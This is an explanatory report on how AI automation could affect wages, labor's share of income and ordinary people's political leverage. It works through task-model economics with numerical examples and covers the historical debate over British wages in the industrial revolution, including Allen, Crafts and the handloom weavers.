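# What happens to incomes and political power when human labor loses market value

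## What does it mean for human labor to lose market value?

Most adults live on wages, their own or those of someone in their household. Governments depend on wages too. Labor income is the main source of tax revenue in advanced economies, as Korinek and Lockwood point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). Since the early nineteenth century, economists have worried that machines might do people's work more cheaply and push wages down. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, but artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do nearly every kind of mental work and, through robots, physical work as well. Many accounts of democracy hold that ordinary people gained a voice in government partly because states and employers needed their work. If those accounts are right, people might lose some of that voice as their work becomes less needed.

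Labor loses market value when employers will pay less for an hour of it than before, after adjusting for inflation. This can happen even when workers' skills have not declined. For example, a translator's labor loses market value when clients can get an acceptable translation from a program for a few cents.

### How a market sets a wage

The simplest account of wages starts with one firm deciding whether to hire one more person. A textbook chapter from Boston University (2024) describes a firm that sells razors for $3 each and can hire as many workers as it likes at $12 apiece. One worker makes 5 razors, two make 12, three make 18, four make 23 and five make 27. The fifth worker therefore adds 4 razors, which sell for $12, just enough to cover the wage. A sixth would add only 3 razors, worth $9, so the firm would lose $3 on the hire and stops at five.

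The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. Labor's marginal product usually shrinks as the workforce grows, because later workers do less urgent jobs. In Cowen and Tabarrok's economics textbook, for example, McDonald's hires more janitors when the wage falls and gives the extra ones less important tasks.

The single firm takes the $12 wage as given, but the wage depends on all the firms that want such workers and all the people willing to do the work. If the wage were well below what another worker would bring in, firms would bid against each other for staff until it rose, and if it were above, they would let people go until it fell. In a competitive market, the wage therefore settles near the value of what the last worker hired adds. The same process sets the price of land or machine time. Because the wage depends on what the last worker adds, wages do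 not use up all of a firm's sales. The five workers' razors sell for $81 and their wages come to $60. The owner gets the other $21 and has to pay for the building and the machines out of it.

New machinery can raise or lower the value of a worker's labor to a firm. A better press might let the fifth worker add 8 razors instead of 4, and if razors still sold for $3, firms would bid wages up. But if a fully automatic press could make the fifth worker's 4 razors for $5, no owner would pay a person $12 to make them. Workers who lost their jobs would then look for work elsewhere, putting downward pressure on wages there.

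All of this assumes many employers and workers who can move between them. If a town has only one razor factory, its owner can pay $9 to people who each bring in $12, because they have nowhere else to go. A union can raise pay by claiming part of the $21. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame slow wage growth for most workers on policy decisions that shifted bargaining power toward employers, and think technology had little to do with it. That is a judgment about the past, and technology can itself change bargaining power, which depends partly on what the employer could do without the workers. For example, a strike worries the owner of an automatic press much less than it worries the owner of a workshop.

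### Four different losses

Someone who predicts that AI will make labor worthless may mean that workers will get a smaller share of income, that an hour's pay will buy less, that fewer people will have jobs, or that a wage will no longer cover what a person needs to survive. Each can happen without the others, except that a wage that once covered those needs can stop doing so only if it falls or necessities become more expensive.

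The labor share is the fraction of national income, or of a sector's output, that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share* explains that statisticians calculate it by dividing what workers earned in a period by what the economy produced in that period. The Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* puts it at 50.4 cents of each dollar of US income in the second quarter of 2026. The rest includes the earnings of the self-employed and the money that replaces worn-out equipment, as well as profit. Because the labor share combines the pay of chief executives and cleaners, it can hold steady while most people's pay falls.

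The real wage is what a worker's pay can buy. By definition, the average real wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker. Wages can therefore rise while the labor share falls, if output per worker grows faster than the share shrinks.

An imaginary country has ten workers and produces 100 units of goods a year. Its labor share is 60%, so each worker gets 6 units. A person needs 2 units to stay alive. Then machines raise output to 1,000 units.

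| Case | Output | Labor share | Total wages | People in work | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 60% | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Smaller share, higher wage | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 10 | 12 |
| Smaller share, fewer jobs | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 5 | 24 |
| Lower wage | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Wage below subsistence | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If output grows tenfold while the labor share falls from 60% to 12%, total wages double from 60 to 120. If the share falls to 3%, total wages halve to 30. Wages stay at 60 only if the share falls to 6%, a tenth of what it was.

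Something like the 12% case may already have happened on a far smaller scale. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, a study of wages in twelve industrialized countries, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. They reason that the shift toward machinery raised output per worker by more than it cut labor's share. To get the estimate, they fit a standard production formula to national data and assume competitive markets. They add that if the share fell because large firms gained the power to overcharge customers or underpay workers, the fall would lower wages. Their figures are averages, so some workers may lose while the average rises.

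Wages and labor's share of income can move in opposite directions in theory as well. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an aging economy that adopts AI. In the model, the effect of AI depends on how easily firms can substitute it for workers. More AI lowers the labor share once substitution is fairly easy, but it lowers the wage only when substitution is easier still. The model's calibration falls between these two thresholds, so more AI raises wages while reducing labor's share of income.

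Total wages can rise while employment falls. In the table's third row, total wages have doubled, but five people earn four times what they did before and the other five have no jobs and earn nothing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), which models an economy approaching full automation, splits a collapse in labor income into lost jobs and lower income per job. Lower pay spreads a loss over everyone, while lost jobs concentrate the same total loss on the people out of work, who may need support at once.

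Losing one kind of job is different from losing jobs altogether. Farming employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs fewer than 2 percent now, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Farm workers' descendants found other work that machines could not do. Much of the dispute about AI and jobs is over whether the people it displaces would find such work.

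### The subsistence wage

The last row of the table describes the most extreme loss. A subsistence wage is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. In *The Iron Law of Wages*, an extract from his 1817 writings, the English economist David Ricardo used a slightly higher standard, the "natural price of labour", which also had to cover raising enough children to keep the number of workers constant. He thought wages tended toward this level but could fall below it, and would then recover only after hardship had reduced the number of workers or demand for them had grown.

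The cost of subsistence is hard to estimate. In *Absolute Poverty*, the economic historian Allen (2017) calculates the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs at local prices, then adds the cost of fuel, clothing and rent. When the economist George Stigler first tried the diet calculation, using American prices from 1939, the result was a year's supply of wheat flour, dried navy beans, cabbage, spinach and evaporated milk. Stigler thought it absurd to recommend such a diet to anyone, but Allen replies that very poor people do eat more or less this way because they have little choice.

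The wage a person needs to survive depends heavily on place, and one that keeps someone alive in Niger can be far below subsistence in Chicago. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 per person per day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The line reflects what the poorest countries count as poor, and most of those countries are warm. Allen found that people in the United States, Britain and France could not have lived on an earlier line of $1.90 a day.

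It also depends on the prices of a few necessities, which can move differently from prices in general. A worker's pay could rise faster than average prices and still fall behind the cost of food and heating. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that AI operators might outbid people for land and energy, and that basic goods might become unaffordable even as a country grows richer.

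People whose wages fall below subsistence do not necessarily starve. In the last row, each of the ten workers earns 1 unit less than the 2 needed to live, so closing the gap would take 10 of the 1,000 units the country produces. Those units could come from savings, family, or a transfer, which is a government payment to a person that is not pay for current work. Whether anyone provides them depends on politics and ownership, and can't be predicted from a wage model.

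### Capital, compute and AGI

If workers receive only 12% or 1% of output, most of the rest goes to owners of capital. Capital means produced things used to make other things, such as machines, buildings and software, and also ownership claims on them, such as company shares. A shareholder in the razor factory gets part of the income from the automatic press, while someone who only worked there does not. So a falling labor share matters much less to a family with a large pension fund than to one with no savings.

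For AI, the most important form of capital is compute, the stock of chips and data centers available to run AI systems. The supply is limited at any moment, so using compute for one job means not using it for another.

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A stricter definition is more useful for studying wages, in which AGI can do every kind of economically valuable work, given enough compute. Restrepo (2025) uses roughly this definition in *We Won't be Missed* and stresses that a task that can be automated may not be worth automating. For example, an AI system might be able to replace a good therapist but need so much compute that hiring the therapist remains cheaper.

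Arguments about pay therefore depend heavily on the condition "given enough compute." In Restrepo's model, compute grows without limit and the labor share falls to zero, but average wages still end up higher than before AGI. Other assumptions lead to much worse results.

### Why the question is also about power

People can withhold their work, and governments can tax it and draft people to do it. Dockworkers who stop loading ships hurt their employer and soon the whole country, and a government at war needs people willing to fight and others to make the weapons. Political leverage is the ability to win concessions from rulers because one can withhold something they need. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this leverage restrains even dictatorships, which must still find people to staff their police and offices. Historians dispute how much it explains the spread of voting rights. But if employers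 and rulers could get the same work from machines, threatening to withhold it would give people less leverage, even if they were comfortably off.

This report tests two claims. The income claim is that once machines can do most or all work cheaply, people who live by working will become poorer unless they get money some other way. The power claim is that ordinary people will lose political influence because those in authority will no longer need their labor, taxes or military service. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes the power claim bluntly, arguing that with AGI, powerful actors would lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, much as some resource-rich states neglect their citizens today.

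Wages and political power need not fall together. Wages might collapse in a country where elections still decided who governed, and voters could then choose a government that taxed the owners of machines and paid everyone an income. Or people might stay prosperous through shares, transfers or even good wages, while officials and firms took less and less notice of them. Kulveit and colleagues call this second outcome relative disempowerment and warn that strong growth could hide it.

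The two losses may also reinforce each other. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) describes a loop in which lost wages widen inequality, rich people gain more influence over government, and a weakened democracy becomes less able to redistribute income. If this is right, voters would find it much easier to secure a claim on the machines' output while employers and governments still needed their work.

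## When do machines raise wages, and when do they lower them?

A better press can raise a razor worker's pay, while a fully automatic one can make the worker unnecessary. Economists study both cases with a task model, in which firms produce output by completing many tasks, each done by people or machines. A razor factory's tasks might include stamping, checking and packing blades, keeping the accounts and dealing with shops. In this model, automation means that machines become able to do a task that only people could do before. The effect on wages depends largely on how much the tasks left to people are worth.

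### From Zeira's model to new tasks

Much of the later work builds on a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). In the model, only highly productive countries adopt inventions that save labor but require more capital. For example, a machine that costs $10 an hour to run is worth having where it replaces someone who earns $15 an hour, but not where workers earn $3. Adopting the machine makes productive countries richer still, which widens the gap between rich and poor countries.

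In Zeira's 1998 model, automation cuts demand for people in the tasks that machines take over. But people doing the other tasks have more capital to work with, which raises their marginal product and their wage. The higher wage then makes the next machine worth buying. In *Automation and Unemployment*, Nakamura and Zeira (2018) acknowledge that the model is flawed because its labor share eventually goes to zero. The actual labor share stayed close to two-thirds for a long time and, despite its recent decline, is still far from zero.

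In papers published in 2018 and 2019, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modeled an economy in which inventors can both automate old tasks and create new ones that people do better than machines. If inventors create new tasks as fast as they automate old ones, labor's share of income can stay steady even as automation continues.

Their papers also named three effects of automation on the demand for labor. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect raises demand for the tasks that people still do, because automation makes output cheaper and people can afford more of it. The reinstatement effect is the work gained when technology creates new tasks for people. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, gives telephone operators, machine technicians and software designers as examples of jobs that new technology created.

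### A worked example

Imagine an economy with 100 workers, 1,000 machines and 100 equally important tasks. Doing 1% more of any one task raises total output by 0.01%. Economists call this way of combining inputs Cobb-Douglas, and it implies that each task always receives the same share of total spending, however cheap it becomes. Machines can do some of the tasks, and on those tasks one machine does as much as one person.

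Suppose machines can do half the tasks. The 1,000 machines spread over 50 tasks, 20 to each, and the 100 workers spread over the other 50, 2 to each. Output per worker is the geometric average, the square root of 20 × 2, or 6.32. Since people do half the tasks and all tasks receive equal spending, workers get half of the output in a competitive market, so the wage is 3.16.

The same steps work for any degree of automation. Let a be the share of tasks that machines do and k the number of machines per worker. Each automated task gets k/a machines and each remaining task gets 1/(1−a) workers. Output per worker is then (k/a)^a × (1/(1−a))^(1−a). Workers receive the fraction 1−a of it, which simplifies to:

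w = (k(1−a)/a)^a

Output per worker is w/(1−a). The table gives results for 10 machines per worker, except in the last column, which shows the wage with 20.

| Share of tasks automated | Labor share | Output per worker | Wage | Wage with 20 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 70% | 3.7 | 2.57 | 3.17 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.3 | 3.16 | 4.47 |
| 70% | 30% | 9.2 | 2.77 | 4.50 |
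| 90% | 10% | 11.0 | 1.10 | 2.05 |

Output rises all the way down the table, but the wage rises and then falls. With 10 machines per worker, the wage peaks at about 3.18, when machines do roughly 54% of the tasks.

The effect of automating one more task out of the hundred depends on how many are already automated. Going from 30 tasks to 31 raises output per worker by 3.2% and cuts labor's share by 1.4%, from 70% to 69%, so the wage rises by 1.7%. Going from 70 tasks to 71 raises output per worker by only 1.4% and cuts labor's share by 3.3%, from 30% to 29%, so the wage falls by 1.9%.

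As automation spreads, the productivity effect weakens because automating each additional task saves less. When machines do 30% of the tasks, a worker costs 2.57 and a machine costs 0.11, so replacing the worker frees up a lot of resources. At 70%, the worker costs 2.77 and the machine 0.65, because the same 1,000 machines have to cover many more tasks and have become scarce. At 90%, the costs are 1.10 and 0.99, so replacing the worker saves little. Meanwhile, the displacement effect grows, because each lost task is a larger share of the tasks workers have left. If a is the share of tasks done by machines and k is the number of machines per worker, the wage rises with automation as long as the productivity effect, ln(k(1−a)/a), is greater than the displacement effect, 1/(1−a).

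Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but barely improves productivity, and the 90% row is an extreme case. A machine that does a job very well and very cheaply can therefore be better for workers in general than one that is only slightly cheaper than they are.

Once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, a machine and a worker cost the same, and the wage is back to 1, its level with no automation. Output per worker is 11. Automating more tasks changes neither the wage nor output, because firms gain nothing by replacing a worker with a machine. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds the same turning point, k/(1+k), in a more general model where tasks are poorer substitutes for each other.

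They also prove that when the stock of capital is fixed, the wage always rises and then falls as machines do more tasks, though its path can vary a lot. In one of their illustrations, also with ten units of capital per worker, the wage climbs faster and faster until machines do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterward it falls by about 85%. People living through the climb would have no reason to expect the drop, so a long record of automation and rising wages does not show that the next round will raise wages too.

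### Why the amount of capital matters

At any given level of automation, more machines raise wages. In the formula, the wage is proportional to k^a, so doubling the number of machines raises it by 23% when they do 30% of the tasks and by 87% when they do 90%. Extra machines increase the output of the automated tasks, which makes the work that only people can do more valuable. They also increase the share of tasks that can be automated before wages start to fall. With 100 machines per worker, the wage keeps rising until machines do about 73% of the tasks.

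Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In the example, if automation rises from 50% to 70% of tasks, the economy needs about 12 machines per worker instead of 10 to keep the wage at 3.16. At 90%, it needs about 32. Investors have a reason to build more machines, since the price of renting one roughly doubles as automation rises from 50% to 70%. But building them takes time, and somebody has to save to pay for them.

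Korinek and Suh find that if the capital stock could adjust at once to its most profitable level, wages would rise with every step of automation until machines could do everything. If it never adjusted, wages would rise and then fall. Any real path lies between the two. They also simulate a sudden burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks for people, as might happen if AI quickly took over most office work. Wages collapse, then recover and grow again once capital has adjusted.

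So a fall in wages might be temporary even if nothing reverses the automation that caused it, but workers who retire before the recovery won't benefit from it. The recovery also depends on some tasks remaining for people, and Restrepo's model of AGI describes an economy in which machines can do every task.

### Do new tasks bring the wage back?

The example also illustrates reinstatement. Suppose machines do 70 of the 100 tasks and the wage is 2.77. Then 40 new tasks appear that only people can do. Machines now do 70 of 140 tasks, so workers' share of output rises from 30% back to 50%.

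New tasks help workers only if the tasks are worth doing. If they added nothing of their own, output per worker would fall from 9.2 to 6.3, and no firm would adopt them. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, people are more productive in newer tasks, so firms have a reason to adopt them. If the 40 new tasks add just enough to keep output per worker at 9.2, the wage rises to 4.6, much higher than it was before machines took any of the workers' tasks.

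How far this applies to AI depends on what a new task is. Korinek and Suh point out that writing instructions for AI systems looked like a new job but consists of old activities: deciding what one wants, drafting, reading the result and judging it. They therefore model work as a fixed set of small mental and physical operations, which new jobs combine in new ways. On that view, a machine that can already do the operations in a new job can do the job as soon as someone invents it. By contrast, when telephone operators were first hired, no machine could listen to a caller and make the right connection. New tasks probably protected workers in the past because machines could not yet do them, and they will protect workers less if AI systems can learn a new job as quickly as people can.

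### Estimates for twelve countries

Wages in the worked example are highest when workers receive about 46% of output. Autor and Kausik prove a general version of this result for competitive economies with constant returns to scale, where doubling both capital and labor doubles output. In these economies, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation that reduces labor's share raises the average wage if the share is above that level and lowers the wage if the share is below it.

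Autor and Kausik estimate that the labor share is above the level that maximizes wages in all twelve countries they studied. They used US data from 1954 to 2019 and data from 1995 onward for Japan and ten European countries. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. The effect is smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark.

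To estimate that the falling labor share accounted for 16% of US wage growth, they applied this relationship to the actual decline, which averaged about 0.1% a year. Most of the growth came from more capital per hour worked and better technology. In the other eleven countries, the labor share rose slightly, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

These estimates are less certain than they look. The US estimate uses 66 years of data, but the other countries have only about 26 years each, and Autor and Kausik had to pool those countries to estimate one common relationship. In the worked example, ten machines per worker has a clear meaning because one machine does one person's work. But national statistics measure capital in money, and the estimated effect depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would reduce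 that logarithm by about 7 and could turn a gain for workers into a loss. The result therefore also depends partly on how much capital counts as equivalent to an hour of labor, which cannot be determined from the data.

The theorem also assumes that technology changes the labor share while the amount of capital stays fixed. Autor and Kausik make a good case that the United States has been on the rising side of the hump, but they offer much less evidence about how far away the peak is, or about what would happen if AI automated many tasks in a few years.

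### Tasks that are hard to automate

Under Cobb-Douglas, tasks can replace one another fairly easily. If machines made one task almost free, firms would use enormous amounts of it, and output would keep growing. That is not very realistic, since a hospital with unlimited free blood tests would still need someone to treat the patients.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, look at the opposite case, where tasks are poor substitutes for one another and the slowest ones, which they call "weak links", limit total output. A translator, for example, might spend half the day drafting and half discussing the text with clients. If a program does the drafting for free, the translator can finish at most twice as many translations, however fast the program becomes. If the whole economy worked this way, output per worker would double and then stop growing. Wages would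 double too, because the time spent with clients would be the only thing still scarce.

The economist William Baumol described a similar pattern in 1967. Industries where productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to become a smaller part of the economy, because their products get cheaper and people don't buy enough extra to make up for it. Spending shifts toward work that is hard to speed up. Aghion and colleagues suggest that automation may drive this shift.

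In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the automated share approaches 100% without reaching it. Workers still end up with about two-thirds of total income. They do a tiny and shrinking share of the tasks, but those tasks are essential and expensive, while everything the machines make is cheap.

This is a much better outcome for workers than the 90% row of the table, but it depends on two conditions. First, automation must not outpace investment by too much, or capital's share can rise to 100%. Second, automation must be the only kind of technical progress, as Aghion and colleagues assume. When they let machines also improve at the tasks they already do, growth and income shares no longer settle as neatly.

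Weak links would also slow growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert, and argues that growth will not speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of such links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a blog post about a later version of the essay, highlights its point that computing power has grown about 100-million-fold while productivity has grown far less.

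Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, applied a task model to the US economy. They estimate that, within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labor. Automation raised growth mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines that improve fast. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

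Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the resulting forecasts differ widely. Jones and Tonetti's figures suggest output will be about 4% higher by 2040, while many AI researchers and company heads expect very large effects within decades or even years. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly machines will take over the weak links. Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on the past, when each generation of machines could do only certain kinds of work. An AI system that could choose the matrix as well as invert it, and then do the next task that held things up, would remove weak links much faster than any earlier machine.

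The two forecasts have opposite implications for wages. If some tasks remain hard to automate for a long time, growth will be slower, but people who can do those tasks will be paid well. If AI can soon do those tasks too, output may grow very fast, but workers may no longer be scarce enough to keep their wages up.

### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumes that everyone earns the same wage and can do any task equally well, but a displaced accountant cannot simply become a surgeon. When Korinek and Suh allow workers to differ in skill and in how easily machines can replace them, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more while most of the workforce loses out. Their basic model also has one representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so it recovers any lost wages as income from machines.

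The model also assumes a competitive labor market. Suppose a union has won $15 an hour for work that would pay $12 elsewhere, and a machine can do it for $14. The employer saves $1 an hour by using the machine, but the worker loses $3 by moving to a $12 job. The economy as a whole loses $2, because a machine that costs $14 an hour has replaced a person whose time is worth $12. Such automation can lower wages even when it adds nothing to output, and firms have the most reason to use it where workers have bargained most successfully.

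Finally, workers in the example move to new tasks instantly and at no cost. Nakamura and Zeira instead assume that people who lose their jobs to machines are unemployed for a period while they look for another. They find that this unemployment shrinks toward zero over time. Firms will keep automating only if wages are high enough to make machines worthwhile, and wages stay high enough only if new tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones. But they assume that the labor share never falls to zero, which they describe as an assumption about the future, so their result does not rule out that outcome.

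Their delay is also short, and everyone finds work again at the going wage. But someone who has spent twenty years learning a trade may never earn as much at anything else, and may stay in it while its pay falls, as many handloom weavers did in nineteenth-century Britain.

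## What happened to British wages in the industrial revolution?

The handloom weavers lost their living while Britain was getting richer. From the late eighteenth century, British firms adopted spinning machines, power looms and better ways of smelting iron. Output per worker began to rise, but for several decades wages rose much less. The economic historian Robert Allen named these decades Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, the German writer who described workers' lives in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). People now often cite the pause in arguments about AI. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, lists a second pause among the technology's main risks. Historians still dispute how large the gap between output and wages was, and whether machines caused it.

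### Allen's figures

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while the real wage rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Based on his growth rates for shorter periods, the pause was worst in the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
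|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

No government office published national income at the time, so Allen pieced these series together. For output he used estimates by the historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley for five separate years between 1760 and 1860, and filled in the years between. For wages he divided Charles Feinstein's estimates of manual workers' earnings by a cost-of-living index. He then added 14% to cover salaried staff and the self-employed, whose earnings he thought had moved in step with manual workers' pay.

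He calculated labor's share of income by multiplying the real wage by the number of people at work. He calculated landowners' rent by multiplying rent per acre by the area of farmland, and counted the rest of national income as profit. Any mistake in output, wages or rent therefore carries over into the estimate of profits.

On these figures, labor's share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. The profit rate (a year's profit divided by the value of the capital that earned it) rose from near 10% to over 20%.

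### Why wages stalled and then caught up

Allen explains both phases with one model, in which machines and workers are poor substitutes for each other. Suppose ten workers each tend one machine, until an invention lets one worker tend two. The ten machines now need only five workers, so ten people compete for five jobs and the wage drops. The owners produce as much as before and pay less in wages, so they have both a reason and the money to build more machines. Once there are twenty machines, output has doubled and the owners need all ten workers again, so they have to bid against each other for staff.

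Allen estimates that if British wages in 1810 had risen by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would have used only about 2% more capital per worker. One reason is that much investment went into housing and streets for growing towns, and each new worker needed about the same amount. Another is that most trades had little choice of equipment. In the 1760s, English weavers used much the same looms as Indian weavers, who earned far less.

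The speed of the recovery depended on saving. Household budgets of the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so in the model all investment comes from owners, who save about 20% of profits and 14% of rents. After 1800, technology improved about three times as fast as before, and capital became scarce and very profitable. As profits took a larger share of income, investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages then rose with output.

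The simulated wage starts to climb at about the right time, which is some evidence for the model because Allen fitted it to the income shares of 1770 and 1860 but not to the years between them. He also argues that bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high, were incidental, because the model works without them. This argument is weaker, because the wars could still have made bread more expensive even if a model that omits them matches the data.

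He concludes that wages could not have kept pace with output, because the country needed high profits to pay for its capital. This follows from his assumption that only property owners saved. If the government had taxed rents and built houses with the money, for example, capital could have caught up with less pressure on wages.

### Two ways of measuring a wage

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, revisited the question with better data, using annual estimates of British output and its price that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues had since published. On these estimates, output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840, compared with Allen's 46%. Crafts also points out that the 12% rise in real wages comes from using Feinstein's cost-of-living index, and that Allen's own index gives 18%. Wages still grew more slowly than output per worker, but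 the gap is much smaller.

The larger disagreement is over labor's share, and it depends on which prices to divide wages by. Suppose a cotton mill pays a worker 10 shillings a week to make 20 yards of cloth, which sell for 1 shilling a yard. The worker gets half of the revenue. Then a better machine raises output to 25 yards, and competition lowers the price to 0.8 shillings. Revenue is still 20 shillings, and the worker still gets 10. That wage now buys a quarter more cloth, 12.5 yards instead of 10, but no more bread, because the price of bread has not changed.

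Economists call the first measure, pay divided by the price of what workers make, the product wage. The second, pay divided by the price of what workers buy, is the consumption wage, which is what people usually mean by the real wage. The average wage equals labor's share times output per worker only when it is measured as the product wage. In the example, output per worker rises by 25%, but the consumption wage and labor's share don't change, and the gain goes to whoever buys the cloth.

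Many of the buyers of British goods were foreigners. Cotton made up about 42% of British exports by 1814–1816, and its price was falling fast. According to figures Crafts cites, a given quantity of British exports paid for 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801.

Allen had no price index for output as a whole, so he calculated labor's share from the consumption wage. Crafts used the same money wages but divided them by the new output prices. In the table, the first three columns set 1770 at 100, and the last two compare Crafts's estimates of labor's share with Allen's.

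| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage | Labor share, Crafts | Labor share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61% | 57% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 56% | 56% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59% | 48% |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 | 61% | 50% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59% | 49% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60% | 44% |

Crafts finds that labor's share of income dipped in the late eighteenth century and had recovered by 1830. Profits rose from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22% to 9%. He thinks economists should not use the industrial revolution as a historical example of machines cutting deeply into labor's share. Crafts (2022), the journal version of the paper, repeats that conclusion.

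Allen had tried to guard against this objection by also calculating labor's share entirely in money, which avoids the choice of price index. He found a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but that calculation rests on older estimates of national income. In later work, Allen used social tables, which are estimates made at the time of the number and income of families in each class. They put labor's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, so Crafts has the better case on labor's share.

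British workers' pay bought about 14% more in 1830 than in 1770, while output per worker rose 25%. Cloth had become cheap, but workers also had to buy food.

Other historians think workers did better than this. Crafts reports that consumption wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840 on Gregory Clark's figures, more than output per worker, and by 35% on Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's. Clark and Feinstein have nearly the same money wages but disagree about prices, especially the price of bread and its share of a family's budget. Clark at first put bread and flour at 18.5% of spending, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, while Feinstein put them at about 30%. Clark later moved close to Feinstein's share but kept his own bread prices. Even with Clark's prices, Allen found a pause in real wage growth, though a milder one.

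*Unreal wages* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) uses the pay of workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day laborers worked. It concludes that estimates based on day wages understate incomes during the industrial revolution. Yearly income can also rise because people work more days, so some of the paper's 35% may be pay for extra work. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series, but using one of them would strengthen his argument about labor's share.

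### A fast-growing population

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. In *When Did Growth Begin*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) argue that this population growth explains why wages stagnated. They offer this as an alternative to the view that capital took most of the gains from new technology.

The Black Death of 1348 and the plagues that followed it halved the population by 1450 and left the survivors with much higher wages. Researchers have used this to estimate how far wages fall when more people work the same land. They estimate that before industrialization, 10% more workers would have lowered the wage by about 5%, even if capital grew in step. Steam power then made land less important, because people could get energy from coal instead of from wood and pasture. By 1860, 10% more workers would have lowered the wage by less than 3%.

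Their wage data come from Clark's series for building workers, which is flat in the eighteenth century and rises steeply after 1800. So they are mostly explaining an earlier stagnation than the one Allen described. They also assume that workers receive their marginal product, which leaves out any loss of bargaining power.

Still, population also plays a large role in Allen's model. When he removed population growth from his simulation, wages kept up with output and the pause disappeared. But wages rose after 1860 even though the population grew just as fast, so he treats population growth as necessary for the pause but not sufficient. In both accounts, more workers share a scarce resource, which is land for Bouscasse and colleagues and capital, which investors could eventually supply, for Allen.

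If population growth was holding wages down, new technology may have kept them from falling. In *Considering the Counterfactual*, Crafts and Mills (2022) estimate that England's population could grow by only 0.4% a year without lowering real wages before 1760, and by 1.5% a year afterward. Crafts estimates that the population actually grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. He calculates that this growth would have cut wages by about 25% in earlier centuries, but wages instead rose by about 12%.

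### The handloom weavers

Average wages can hide what happened to people in a particular trade. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) follows the cotton weavers, who first gained from machines and then lost almost everything.

Making cloth takes two main steps, spinning cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand, so merchants competed for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and families could do it at home. Many former spinners took it up, and the number of handloom weavers in cotton rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. Automating spinning raised the pay for weaving, which is an example of the productivity effect.

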